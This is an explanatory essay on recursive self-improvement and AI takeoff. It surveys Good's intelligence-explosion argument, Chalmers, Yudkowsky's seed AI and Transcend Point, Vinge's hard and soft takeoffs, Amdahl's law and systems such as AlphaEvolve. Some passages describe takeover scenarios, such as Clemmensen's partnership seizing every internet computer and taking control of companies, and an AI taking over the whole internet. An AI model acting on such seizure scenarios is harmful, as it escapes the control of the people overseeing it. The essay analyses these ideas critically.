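# Recursive self-improvement and AI takeoff: can gains in a program's own code compound into superhuman intelligence?

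## What recursive self-improvement means

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI improves itself or its successors, and those improvements make it better at producing further improvements. Writers have discussed this process since about 1960 because it might take machines from roughly human ability to far beyond it, a transition they call a takeoff. For decades most of the discussion took place outside universities, much of it on internet mailing lists in the 1990s. Members of those lists used "transhuman intelligence" to mean intelligence clearly greater than any human's, which later writers mostly call superintelligence. The idea has since reached the companies that build AI, which already use their models to help build the next ones.

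### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its standard form. In an early version, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at greater expense, one to match a human baby, and for a little more money one to match "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected an explosive development in science to follow, and guessed 1978 as the date.

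Three years later Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reduced the argument to a few sentences. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. In premises and conclusion, his reasoning goes like this:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
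3. So an ultraintelligent machine can design better machines than people can.
4. Each better machine is also a better designer, and finds a better design in its turn.
5. So machine intelligence will keep climbing until it leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument depends on step 4, which he left unstated. The first improvement is fairly safe to infer. People designed the ultraintelligent machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it can design a machine better than any of theirs, including itself. But that reasoning doesn't establish how much better the new machine will be, and a long series of tiny gains need not add up to a large one.

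The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) made the gap precise in *The Singularity*. He considers the first AI that is more intelligent than its makers and the margin between them. If each AI builds a successor that beats it by at least that margin, superintelligence will follow after enough generations. To justify that condition, he needs what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Chalmers regards this as the most crucial assumption in the argument and describes several ways it could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, more intelligent systems might not be better designers, or returns might diminish, so that a 10 per cent gain in one generation allows only 5 per cent in the next, then 2.5 per cent, and so on.

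In that last case, the gains never stop, but together they raise intelligence by only about 21 per cent. A steady gain of 10 per cent per generation would multiply it more than a hundredfold in fifty generations. Someone who saw only the first generation could not tell which process was under way.

Good considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling. If it did, he wrote, people might have to settle for programs that were fantastically useful for retrieving information but composed uninspired music. He thought it "odds on" that no ceiling exists. In a note, he asked whether a brain above a certain size might become impossible to organise, which would explain why people are not cleverer. He preferred more mundane explanations, such as that a larger head would make us top-heavy. He did not consider the case in which better designs exist but each generation of machines makes less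 progress towards them than the last.

All these percentages also assume a scale of intelligence, and there is no agreed one. Chalmers avoids this problem by replacing intelligence with a narrower ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming. It is reasonable to think that a better programmer can write a program that is even better at programming. Other abilities, such as doing science, would then grow only to the extent that they correlate with programming skill, which has to be determined for each ability.

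### Four things that "self-improving" can mean

Plenty of ordinary software, such as a spam filter, improves in some sense and can be called a "self-improving program," but it has little to do with Good's loop.

Each time a user marks a message as junk, a spam filter adjusts the weight it gives to words such as "prize", and its sorting becomes more accurate. The rule for adjusting the weights stays as the programmers wrote it. After ten years and a million messages, the filter has a lot of information about junk mail but is no better at learning than it was on its first day.

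The company that sells the filter may also tune it with a separate program that tries thousands of settings, scores each on a set of test messages and keeps the best. This improves the filter, but the filter plays no part in the tuning, and the tuning program itself doesn't change. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, classifies cases like this, where one component optimises another, as non-recursive optimisation.

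Suppose next that the programmers add a module that rewrites the filter's code to make it run faster, and that they let the module rewrite its own code too. Both now run in half the time. The filter still sorts the same messages into the same folders, and the module finds the same improvements sooner. This is subsystem optimisation, which makes a component run faster or use fewer resources without changing what the whole system can do.

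Recursive self-improvement would also require the module to change how it searches for improvements, so that the new module finds ones the old module would have missed, including further changes to its search method. In Yampolskiy's phrase, such a system "gets better at getting better". To test this, one could give the old and new modules the same unfamiliar program and the same computing time, and compare the improvements they find.

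Researchers disagree about how broadly to define recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy describes a true recursive self-improver as, in theory, free from diminishing returns. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term far more broadly, including for cases where people still do almost all of the work, where the AI builds a new system without changing itself, and where the gains soon fizzle out. The broader definition is more practical, because one that rules out diminishing returns assumes an answer to the point Chalmers found most doubtful.

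Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who took part in the mailing-list debates from the 1990s on, made a related distinction between weak and strong self-improvement. *Re: Seed AI milestones* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes a weakly self-improving process as one in which an improver of constant power works on a growing store of content. His examples include human culture, in which each discovery makes others easier but the brains making them stay the same, and the evolution of our ancestors' genes. In a strongly self-improving process, the gains improve the improver itself. The filter that learns from marked messages is weak, and the module that improves its own searching is strong. Yudkowsky warned against reasoning from one kind to the other. He thought at the time that culture and human evolution had grown roughly exponentially, but that a strong process might start out slower and end up faster.

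Eric Baum, who wrote *What Is Thought?*, disputed the distinction in 2006. He argued that the top level of a mind may be a simple, fixed piece of code that picks whichever lower module performs best, so improving only the modules might produce just as much intelligence. He added that culture has given people new ways of thinking, such as the axiomatic method, so a supposedly weak process had improved the thinkers too. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, answered that it hardly matters which layer does the work so long as the whole system can apply its intelligence to itself, and that humans cannot access most of their own machinery. "Try thinking your neurons into running at 200MHz instead of 200Hz," he wrote. Baum's examples do blur the line, because a person with mathematical training discovers things that the same person without it would not. The remaining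 difference is one of degree, but it could be very large, because nobody can edit a brain the way a programmer edits code.

### Seed AI

Yudkowsky also coined the term "seed AI" for an AI that people build to redesign itself, and that starts out less able than they are. In *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) requires a seed AI to understand its own source code and be able to rewrite both the code and the architecture, meaning the program's overall design rather than the efficiency of its parts. The AI redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses that intelligence to redesign itself again, and repeats this until it either exhausts the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create nanotechnology (manufacturing at the scale of molecules), with which it could build more hardware.

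This claim is harder to defend than Good's, because Good defined his machine as a superb designer. A seed AI is at first a worse designer than its programmers, who have to supply every part it cannot yet make. Chalmers accepts that the process could in principle start well below human level, if some system at that level could improve itself. He adds that it is not obvious that any such system exists, and that humans are still the clearest case of a designer able to start the process.

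### Speed and capability

A machine can surpass people by thinking faster or by thinking better. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge distinguished the two in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay that popularized the word "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence. He called a mind like ours that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and anything beyond that "strong superhumanity". To illustrate the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind running at enormous speed would produce a single human insight in "a thousand years of doggy living". He allowed that the result might be different if the dog's mind were rewired first.

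Suppose that human-level AIs take two years to double the speed of computers, and that they run on the computers they design. The next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. If nothing intervenes, infinitely many doublings fit within four years. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff made this argument in 1985, and Yudkowsky published a version of it in 1996. The AIs in this example get faster but no cleverer, so Chalmers treats a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion as logically independent, though each would contribute to the other. Ord makes a similar criticism of recent economic models of AI progress. Many of them track how much work AI can do with a given amount of computing power, and he would call what they describe a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion.

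Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind is a stronger objection to a seed AI than to machines that already match human researchers. Centuries of work by ordinary human minds have produced insights that no single person could have reached, so many fast, human-level thinkers might make a lot of progress without being individually brilliant. No similar record exists for programs well below that level.

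### Hard takeoff, soft takeoff, or none

In September 1998, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, spent two weeks discussing Vinge's ideas. Yudkowsky, Max More and the economist Robin Hanson were among those who argued over how fast change would come. Hanson forwarded Vinge's reply on 16 September. In that reply, *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge (1998) sorted possible futures into three kinds: no singularity, or none that anyone could recognise; a hard takeoff; and a soft takeoff. He remarked that betting on such things was "really foolish now", then ranked particular scenarios from most to least likely.

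Vinge ranked first a very hard takeoff arising from fine-grained distributed systems, in which great numbers of small computing devices work together. His second scenario was no singularity at all, because people never get beyond software engineering as they know it and fail to manage the complexity of their programs. Two milder scenarios tied for third. One was intelligence amplification, in which technology makes people more capable. The other was "Metaman", Gregory Stock's picture of humanity and its machines as a single organism, from which Vinge expected a very gentle takeoff.

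Vinge therefore thought the two most likely outcomes were the most violent takeoff and no takeoff at all, though he attached no probabilities. The ranking also doesn't bear directly on seed AI. Elsewhere in the message he gave artificial intelligence a "high possibility of a hard takeoff", but he did not include it among the four scenarios he ranked. Hanson complained the same day, fairly, that Vinge had dramatic opinions about timing and would not defend them. The ranking is one well-informed person's hunch, and his classification has proved more useful.

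In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) said that a soft takeoff takes years, and that people may disagree even afterwards about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff, he said, might take less than 100 hours and come without obvious precursors. Other writers call these "slow" and "fast" takeoffs. Vinge also suggested a possible law that would explain a no-singularity outcome, under which the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each thousandfold increase in hardware power would then add only the same fixed amount to what software can do.

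### Why the speed matters

The speed of a takeoff determines how much warning people get. If AI systems take several years to pass through the middle range of ability, some will fail or do damage while they are still weak enough to correct, and their makers and governments can learn from it. Ord points out that larger jumps in capability from one model to the next would take this opportunity away. He also expects recursive self-improvement to speed up the creation of dangers more than the work that reduces them, such as safety research and public deliberation, and to widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind. Self-improvement could do this without an explosion. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then held steady, a decade's progress would arrive every year.

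Vinge compared the onset of a hard takeoff to an avalanche or an earthquake, and thought it was quite possibly beyond any rational planning. Any precautions would have to be in place beforehand. Good argued that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, but only if it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. People would have a few days to find out whether it was that docile in a hard takeoff and years in a soft one, though they may not use those years if they can't agree that the takeoff has begun.

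### From small gains to large ones

Many of the improvements a self-improving program would have to make are unremarkable on their own. Programmers speed up routines, save memory and find better settings every day, and none of these jobs looks out of reach for a machine. *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* distinguishes around thirty sublevels on which an AI might improve itself, with returns that diminish on each sublevel but could multiply across them. Thirty gains of 10 per cent make a factor of about seventeen if they multiply, but only four if they add. Either way, the result could be a program that does the same things as before, only faster, like the sped-up dog mind in Vinge's example. It is therefore unclear whether improvements that look easy one by one can add up to transhuman intelligence.

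## What happens when a program optimises its own code

The simplest case of a program improving its own code is a compiler that compiles itself. A compiler translates code written in a language such as C++ into machine code, the elementary instructions that a processor can carry out. An optimising compiler also looks for ways to get the same result with less computation. If a program multiplies the same two numbers on each of a million passes through a loop, the compiler can move the multiplication in front of the loop so that it happens once. It can also delete instructions that have no effect on the output.

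A compiler is a program too, so its makers can run it on its own code. If it speeds up other programs, it should also speed up itself, and its makers can then run the faster version on its own code again.

### Why the second run changes nothing

Suppose an optimiser doubles the speed of any program it hasn't already worked on, and takes an hour to process a program of its own size. Its makers run it on itself, and an hour later they have a version that is twice as fast. They then run this new version on itself. It finishes in thirty minutes without changing anything, because it looks for the same inefficiencies as the old version, which has already removed them all. Every later run will have the same result.

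Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursion, Magic*, explained the failure by pointing to the compiler's purpose. A compiler must preserve a program's outputs exactly, and it comes nowhere near understanding what the program does or why, so it can't replace the program's method with a better one. When it optimises itself, its method of finding improvements therefore stays the same. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), Yudkowsky compared such a compiler to someone who buys a single bond. An investor who puts $100,000 into bonds at 5 per cent and reinvests four-fifths of the interest increases their capital by 4 per cent a year, but the compiler improves only once and has no further gains to reinvest.

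Yudkowsky noticed an exception, which is that a compiler might have so many possible optimisations to search that it runs out of time before trying them all. A faster version would get further through the list, so a second run would find something new. He supposed that the first run makes the compiler 20 per cent faster. It can then do 20 per cent more searching in the same time, and if the gain grows in proportion, the next version is 24 per cent faster than the original. The one after that is 24.8 per cent faster, and the series never passes 25 per cent, because each run adds only a fifth of what the previous run added.

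Yudkowsky called the assumption of proportional gains unrealistic. The assumption is probably generous, since a sensible compiler tries the most promising optimisations first. A commenter on the essay described the gains from a related technique already in use, profile-guided optimisation, as worthwhile but modest. In this technique, a compiler uses measurements from a program's runs to decide what to speed up.

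### Clemmensen's partnership of person and computer

Yudkowsky credited the self-optimising compiler to Dan Clemmensen, another participant in the mailing-list debates. Clemmensen's own scenario, in *Paths to the Singularity* (1996), was more ambitious because it included a person. He expected the first superhuman intelligence to be a partnership between a computer system and one or more people. The people would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, using only a joystick and a microphone for input. The computer would store and retrieve information, calculate, and present its results as a moving picture, as a flight simulator does. He preferred this to AI alone because it needed no breakthrough in understanding the mind.

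Once the partnership was modestly more inventive than the cleverest human, it would start rewriting its own software. Performance-monitoring tools would show which parts of the code ran most often and were therefore most worth speeding up. Clemmensen thought this phase would last a few hours at most, until the partnership had fully optimised its use of every computer available to it, probably all those on the internet. The partnership would then take control of suitable companies and order new machine tools and more computers. He thought this would take a human-level intelligence between a few days and three weeks.

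In a later message, Clemmensen (1998) compared the internet's computing power to a supercooled liquid, which stays liquid below its freezing point until a seed crystal makes it freeze. The missing software was the seed crystal in this comparison. But he too expected software optimisation to run out, which he thought would happen within hours. After that, growth in his scenario comes largely from extra hardware.

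Hanson doubted that the improvements would come so easily. Clemmensen quotes and answers him in *Re: Darwinian Extropy* (1996). Hanson compared the problem to improving the world economy, where people understand the basics and can make changes for the better, but good changes are hard to find and each usually brings only a minor improvement. He suspected Clemmensen of imagining a long series of easily found "big wins". Clemmensen agreed that he was, and pointed to thirty years in which computing capability had doubled about every eighteen months. He added that computer makers already used their own machines to design the next generation, though they had not yet tied the steps together closely enough for a runaway process.

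The hardware trend gives each of them some support. There was a long series of large improvements, as Clemmensen said, but a whole industry of engineers had to find them. Each doubling took about as long as the last, even though the engineers had better computers each time.

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher who also took part, raised a different difficulty in *Re: Hyper-AI's vs Transhumans* (1998). He agreed that people and computers working together were the most likely route to superintelligence. But the user interface might soon limit a partnership that improved its own software, and fixing it would require expertise in how people use computers. Further obstacles might require hardware design, psychology or neuroscience. Sandberg pointed out that no single person can build a car from scratch, because the work requires mining, metalworking, electronics, chemistry and much else. He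 expected superintelligence to require a similarly wide community and to take at least a few years.

Clemmensen answered the next day by calling his own view the "spike" and Sandberg's the "swell". In a spike, one person or a handful makes the transition in days or weeks. In a swell, a large part of the research community makes it over perhaps a decade. He thought they disagreed about whether one boost to intelligence would be large enough to make the next one quick to find, without a laboratory of specialists for each new problem. Sandberg accepted the summary and added that a spike needs techniques that raise general intelligence. He expected techniques that mainly amplify particular skills, and making code run faster is a very particular skill.

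Clemmensen conceded that history favoured a gradual swell over a sudden spike. Movable type, the computer and the graphical interface all made people more capable, and none set off a runaway process. He argued that history can't be a guide because a spike can happen only once. This argument removes the historical evidence against a spike without giving any reason to expect one.

### The Plan to Singularity

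*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 2000) made the self-optimising compiler one step in a longer programme. It started from a finished seed AI and worked backwards through what would have to exist first. Its timeline had fourteen stages, with a target date of 2010 and a preferred date of 2005. The early stages centred on two projects. Flare was a programming language designed to make it easy for software to annotate any part of a program. Aicore was an AI framework built from modules that each dealt with one subject, such as source code or cash flow. Under the plan, programmers would adopt both because they made ordinary software cheaper to write, and an industry would grow up around them.

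The self-optimising compiler was the ninth stage. By then, Aicore modules could follow the logic of a Flare program and rewrite it as machine code, and could also turn machine code back into readable, commented source code. An AI could then examine and optimise every part of its own program. The compiler would be more capable than the optimiser that doubles a program's speed, because it would work from the logic behind the code.

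Even two stages later, when Aicore's modules would be learning to connect themselves to one another and the AI would be improving some of its own code, Yudkowsky judged the result "necessary, but not sufficient" for a takeoff. As with the compiler, he expected "a superbly optimized design", perhaps with some interesting new tricks, but not a wholly new design with a new purpose. The AI might be capable of all kinds of coding tricks and still be unable to do scientific research or discuss philosophy with a person. It would lack what he called a spark of creativity, which people would have to add in a separate project. He expected that project to be the hardest that humanity had ever attempted.

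Yudkowsky also considered a "Planetary AI Pool", through which AIs worldwide would exchange useful pieces of code and rules of thumb. The pool would apply enormous computing power to tweaking bits of code, but with no more intelligence than the best single machine. He wondered whether all the easy improvements would come in the first two days, after which nothing interesting would happen. The same worry applies to the compiler, though he did not say so, because it too has a fixed ability to find improvements and a limited number of inefficiencies to remove.

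Yudkowsky marked much of the plan as obsolete after the Singularity Institute was founded in July 2000. He had come to think a private team might build a seed AI with fewer resources, but he kept the staged plan as a fallback.

### Amdahl's law

A large improvement to one component may do little for the whole program. Suppose a program runs for 100 seconds and spends 20 of them in one routine. If that routine becomes ten times faster, it takes 2 seconds and the program takes 82, which makes the program about 22 per cent faster. Even if the routine took no time, the program would still need 80 seconds, so improving that routine can't make the program more than 25 per cent faster.

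The general rule is Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl. If a part takes up a fraction *p* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

However large *s* becomes, this factor can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*). Speeding up a part also leaves less to gain from improving it again. The routine that took 20 per cent of the time now takes 2.4 per cent, and a second tenfold speed-up would cut the total only from 82 seconds to 80.2. For further gains, an optimiser has to move on to other parts of the program, which may require different skills.

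Gains multiply when they apply to the same work, as when a better algorithm halves the number of steps and a better chip halves the time per step. Improvements to separate components usually don't multiply. If thirty routines each take a thirtieth of the running time and each becomes 10 per cent faster, the whole program becomes only 10 per cent faster.

A compiler also can't speed up the person in Clemmensen's partnership. If human decisions take up a fifth of the time in each round of improvement, the rounds can never come more than five times as fast, even with an infinitely fast computer. Sandberg's warning about the user interface describes the same kind of bottleneck.

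### AlphaEvolve

Google has used its AI models to speed up the training of such models. *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a Google DeepMind agent of the same name, which runs on Gemini, Google's family of large language models. The Gemini models propose changes to a piece of code, automatic tests run and score each version, and the most promising versions become the starting point for further proposals.

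Google's engineers applied AlphaEvolve to a kernel, a small program that runs directly on an AI chip and repeats one operation many times. Gemini's training depends on this kernel, which multiplies matrices (grids of numbers). The kernel divides each multiplication into smaller blocks, or tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on details of the chip. The engineers collected matrix shapes from real use. AlphaEvolve used half of these shapes to develop a rule for choosing tile sizes, and the engineers tested the rule on the other half.

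The new rule made the kernel 23 per cent faster on average than the rule Google's experts had designed, and it shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. The search took days, whereas the experts would have needed weeks or months. The new rule changed how the kernel divides its work but not the operation the kernel performs, so this is subsystem optimisation. It is also a real case of an AI system speeding up the production of the models it runs on.

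Amdahl's law gives the kernel's share of training time. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 18.7 per cent less time. If that saving shortens training by 1 per cent, the kernel must have taken about 5.3 per cent of the original training time. Allowing for rounding in the 1 per cent figure, its share could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 per cent. If the share was 5.3 per cent, even a kernel that took no time would shorten training by only that much. A second speed-up of 23 per cent would save 0.8 per cent of the original training time, and a third would save 0.7 per cent.

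Google DeepMind reported further uses in *AlphaEvolve* (2026), but gave no new figure for Gemini's training time. Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve in designing its AI chips, and the system had suggested compiler strategies that cut the storage space software needs by nearly 9 per cent. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. By Amdahl's law, the changes must have affected at least half of that model's training time. The model's quality also improved, so the changes probably did more than speed up the same calculation.

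Other AI systems have produced much larger gains on individual kernels. *KernelEvolve* (2025) describes a system at Meta that sped up production workloads by 1.5 to 2 times and cut development time from weeks to hours. Voss (2026) reported in *Google MaxKernel Boosts TPU Throughput by 2.32x* that Google's MaxKernel made eight production kernels 2.32 times as fast on average as versions written by people. The same gain on a kernel that takes 5 per cent of the running time would speed up the whole program by about 3 per cent. If a system could do as well on kernels that together took 80 per cent of the time, the program would run about 1.8 times as fast.

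Automation therefore weakens the objection from Amdahl's law, because a program can optimise many components that engineers would never have had time for. The total gain is still limited, because a kernel can't do arithmetic faster than the chip allows. Once most kernels are close to that limit, only a different calculation or a different chip will help.

### Spending the savings on search

The best reply to all this is that extra speed can improve a program's results. The optimiser that doubles its own speed gains nothing further because its job is fixed, but many programs do better when they have time to try more possibilities. *The Plan to Singularity* calls these programs "scalable software" and gives as its standard example Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov after its makers had added a great deal of computing power. Similarly, a scheduling rule that AlphaEvolve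 found recovers 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources on average, so the company can run more tasks on the same machines.

In a recent experiment, faster search produced better kernels, the programs on which AI itself runs. *CompoundingKernel* (Dumoulin, 2026) gave AI agents definitions of 235 kernel-writing problems but no example kernels to copy. An archive kept every correct kernel, and a language model chose which one to develop next or asked for a new design. On the 209 problems with a public ranking, the resulting kernels were 4.40 times as fast as the benchmark's reference versions. Given the same amount of time, this language-model controller beat a conventional search algorithm on 35 of 38 problems by making 2.4 times as many correct attempts.

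More speed did not help everywhere, however. Over a thousand agents ran at once, and Dumoulin found that the search was limited by how fast the system could take reliable measurements, not by how many agents were proposing kernels. Changing how the system restarted raised the evaluation rate by a factor of 3.6. Under Amdahl's law, faster agents would have done little because they would not have sped up the measurements.

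Extra search may also yield less and less. If a game program has to consider six plausible moves at every turn, it needs six times the computing power for each further turn it looks ahead. Vinge's suggested logarithmic law for software has the same form. If it holds, doubling a program's speed yields only a tenth of the improvement that a thousandfold increase would. Gemini's 1 per cent saving in training time, if used for more computation, would yield about a seven-hundredth of the improvement from that thousandfold increase.

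Search can occasionally do better than this by finding a new method. AlphaEvolve discovered a way to multiply two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method, which was based on Volker Strassen's 1969 work. No compiler would have made that change, because it required a different algorithm rather than a faster version of the old one. A wide enough search can therefore go beyond the superb optimisation that Yudkowsky expected, at least on a small scale. AlphaEvolve still relied on people to choose the problem, write a skeleton program and supply a test for correct answers.

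## The 1998 argument that each gain pays for the next

Extra computing power can improve a program's results, but a takeoff also requires the better results to make the program better at improving itself. In September 1998 Yudkowsky argued that this would happen beyond a certain point. He was answering Max More, a philosopher who had helped found the Extropian movement. More had no doubt that people would eventually build human-level AI, but he thought it "doubtful" that drastically superintelligent machines would follow at once. He remarked that most people instead doubted that human-level AI was possible but found the jump beyond it easy to accept.

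Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection in the debate over Vinge's ideas, because it concerns how minds and programs work and so might have an answer. He began listing every property of a seed AI that would affect the answer, then realised that the list should be a separate document. It became *Coding a Transhuman AI*, a design for a seed AI, which he announced on 7 September when it was about half finished. The design was still only on paper the following June, when another member of the mailing list asked whether he had started building it. Yudkowsky answered that he first had to make sure there would be an internet capable of running it and programmers capable of coding it.

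### Intelligence, efficiency and power

Yudkowsky described a seed AI's progress in terms of power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the raw computing power the AI runs on, and efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power. In a later message, he suggested a test for efficiency. If two AIs find the same solution in the same time, the one that uses half the processing power or memory is better optimised. He admitted that intelligence has no good definition, and suggested concentrating on the ability to write code, which can be measured with particular programming tasks. Chalmers took a similar approach twelve years later.

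In the short run, computing power is fixed. Even an AI that took over the whole internet would have to wait months for faster chips. But a more intelligent AI can write better code for itself, which does the same work with less hardware. The AI can use the freed hardware to search more deeply or run new abilities. This makes it more intelligent, and it can then look for further improvements to its code.

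The self-optimising compiler doesn't use the computing power it saves to become more intelligent. Citing that case, Yudkowsky called optimisation useless "except insofar as it frees up power for more intelligence".

The loop can fail if greater intelligence does too little to improve the AI's code, or if better code adds too little intelligence. Suppose an AI becomes 10 per cent more intelligent and can therefore make its code 30 per cent more efficient. If the extra efficiency makes it another 12 per cent more intelligent, the second gain is larger than the first and the process is speeding up. If the same 30 per cent makes it only 3 per cent more intelligent, the process is dying out.

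Hal Finney, another member of the Extropians list, suggested that intelligence might be just a matter of search, with the steeply diminishing returns that search often has. Yudkowsky replied that quantum computers should, in theory, be able to handle searches that grow exponentially. This is wrong for search in general, because although the best possible quantum method cuts a search of a million steps to about a thousand, the number of steps still grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

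### Bottlenecks and the Transcend Point

In Yudkowsky's terms, an AI has bottlenecked when a gain in intelligence brings almost no further gain in efficiency. It might get past the bottleneck by taking more time. Running at a tenth of its normal speed, for example, it could search as widely as if it had ten times the power. He doubted that this would be enough if the obstacle lay deep in the AI's architecture.

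The "Transcend Point" is where the loop begins to sustain itself. From there, each gain in intelligence adds enough efficiency to produce an equal or greater gain, or at least one that keeps the loop going. The "Singularity Point" comes later, when the AI can also improve its hardware, so its power is no longer fixed.

Yudkowsky guessed that an AI would reach the Transcend Point when it understood its own architecture. Without that understanding, he wrote, it "can only optimize optimizers". It can speed up its existing parts, including the ones that do the optimizing, but it soon runs out of things to fix. With that understanding, it can write new abilities for itself or design a better AI. His one precedent was EURISKO, an earlier self-modifying program that could not program itself to work in new subjects. He also guessed that architecture would be the last bottleneck, but attached "no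 great force" to that claim. He was right to be cautious, because EURISKO's failure doesn't show what obstacles a program would meet after getting past the point where EURISKO stopped.

He thought the human level would not be another bottleneck because a machine with every human ability would also have a computer's speed and accuracy, a combination he called "the AI Advantage". He imagined a Kasparov who wonders how to get a queen onto a certain square and, a fraction of a second later, has examined a million moves. He also imagined a programmer with a "codic cortex", a part of the mind that perceives code as directly as the visual cortex perceives shapes. He compared human programmers, who have nothing like it, to people trying to learn geometry without a visual cortex.

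This answers part of More's objection. An AI that equalled people at their best skills would be far ahead of them at others, so calling it "human-level" would be misleading. But More had already granted that a human-level AI could easily be made to think faster. He doubted that faster thinking would produce fundamentally better ideas about intelligence. Being able to examine a million chess moves a second helps with that only if the problem can be solved by search.

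Yudkowsky forecast a bottleneck followed by a "sharp snap upwards". The snap would begin below human level, pass it rapidly and stop only when the AI was intelligent enough to build much faster hardware. Its size would depend on how inefficient the first design was. If a crude seed AI needed a hundred times the computing power of a human brain, then once it became as efficient as the brain, its old intelligence would take up only 1 per cent of the machine, leaving the rest for new abilities.

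He also described a case in which More would be right for years. If human programmers wrote more efficient code than evolution did, a seed AI might match people while using a tenth of the brain's computing power. With no waste left to remove, it might then stay at the human level through two or three doublings of computing power. He thought it would get past that level within ten years at most.

In 1999 Jeff Davis, also on the list, pointed out that if the first seed AI ran on the minimum hardware it needed, its improved descendants would have no more than that, and asked how the jump could then be unbounded. Yudkowsky replied that a first seed AI would be so inefficient that the same hardware should easily be enough for transhuman intelligence. That could be true, but it would still leave a limit. Until the AI can get better hardware, its progress depends on how much inefficiency its makers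 left in.

### Putting numbers on the loop

In a message to Hanson, Yudkowsky (1998), in *AI big wins*, wrote the process out as a series. He used a function *C*, which Hanson had suggested, to stand for the improvement in intelligence that an AI can make to itself, given its power *P*, its optimisation *O* and its current intelligence *I*. With power and optimisation held constant, the gains are:

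- first gain = *C*(*P*, *O*, *I*)
- second gain = *C*(*P*, *O*, *I* + first gain)
- third gain = *C*(*P*, *O*, *I* + first gain + second gain)

The total improvement is the sum of all the gains. Yudkowsky gave no numbers, but it is easy to reconstruct the argument with some. Let *g*, the feedback ratio, be the size of each gain divided by the size of the one before. If the first gain is *a* and *g* never changes, the total after *n* gains is

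*a*(1 − *gⁿ*) / (1 − *g*).

When *g* is below 1, this total approaches *a*/(1 − *g*) and never passes it. The table starts from a first gain of 10 per cent and measures every gain as a percentage of the AI's original intelligence.

| Feedback ratio (*g*) | Total after 10 gains | Total after 50 gains | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 500% | none |
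| 1.1 | 159% | about 11,600% | none |

The compiler that became 20 per cent faster, then 24 per cent, then 24.8 per cent had a feedback ratio of 0.2. At a ratio of 0.9, the AI keeps improving forever but only doubles its intelligence. Yudkowsky's looser definition of the Transcend Point requires only that each gain keep the reaction going, which isn't enough to remove this limit. His stricter definition removes it by requiring each gain to be at least as large as the last.

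Small differences in *g* matter a great deal when it is close to 1. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the limit, and raising it to 0.975 doubles it again. Nobody can measure intelligence precisely enough to tell whether a gain of 10 per cent was followed by one of 9.5 per cent or one of 10.5 per cent, yet the first process can at most triple the AI's intelligence and the second has no limit.

The doubtful assumption is that *g* stays constant. On fixed hardware the AI must eventually run out of waste to remove, and *g* must then fall below 1. Yudkowsky himself presumed that the series has a finite sum, and called a small sum a bottleneck and a large one a breakthrough. His argument requires *g* to stay above 1 only until the AI can design much better hardware. If *g* is 1.1 for the first 25 gains and 0.5 afterwards, the AI reaches nearly twelve times its original intelligence. If *g* drops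 after five gains, its intelligence rises by only 76 per cent.

The series also leaves out time. A gain might take an hour or ten years, and an AI with a *g* of 0.9 that works faster reaches the same limit sooner. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky's phrases "short time", "rapidly" and "self-sustaining" were too vague for a technical argument. His more basic complaint was that he had expected an argument that a breakthrough was plausible, and Yudkowsky had only listed it as one of many logical possibilities. That complaint is fair, because the series shows what a breakthrough would require but gives no reason to think that *C* has the right shape.

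### Why Yudkowsky expected no steady progress

Yudkowsky answered that self-improvement would be either negligible or enormous. He claimed that if an AI's rate of improvement depends on its current level, any reasonable formula gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp". This is a mathematical mistake. If the rate of improvement is inversely proportional to the level already reached, the AI keeps improving forever but never takes off, because each doubling takes four times as long as the last.

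Yudkowsky's better argument was that computers and brains work at such different speeds that an AI improving itself would probably finish a round of changes either almost at once or after an extremely long time. He wrote that it would be a "remarkable coincidence" if the process ran at just the pace that looks slow and steady to people. He allowed that it might still look steady if programmers could work only on AIs that changed at a pace they could follow. In an earlier message, he had said that slow improvement would come only from human intervention or added power.

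Yudkowsky's argument is about an AI improving itself without people or extra hardware. AI companies have had both. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes a progression from people writing all the company's code, to chatbots supplying short snippets, to agents editing entire files, and treats full recursive self-improvement as still to come. Steady progress of this kind is therefore not evidence for or against his argument.

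### The human level as a possible limit

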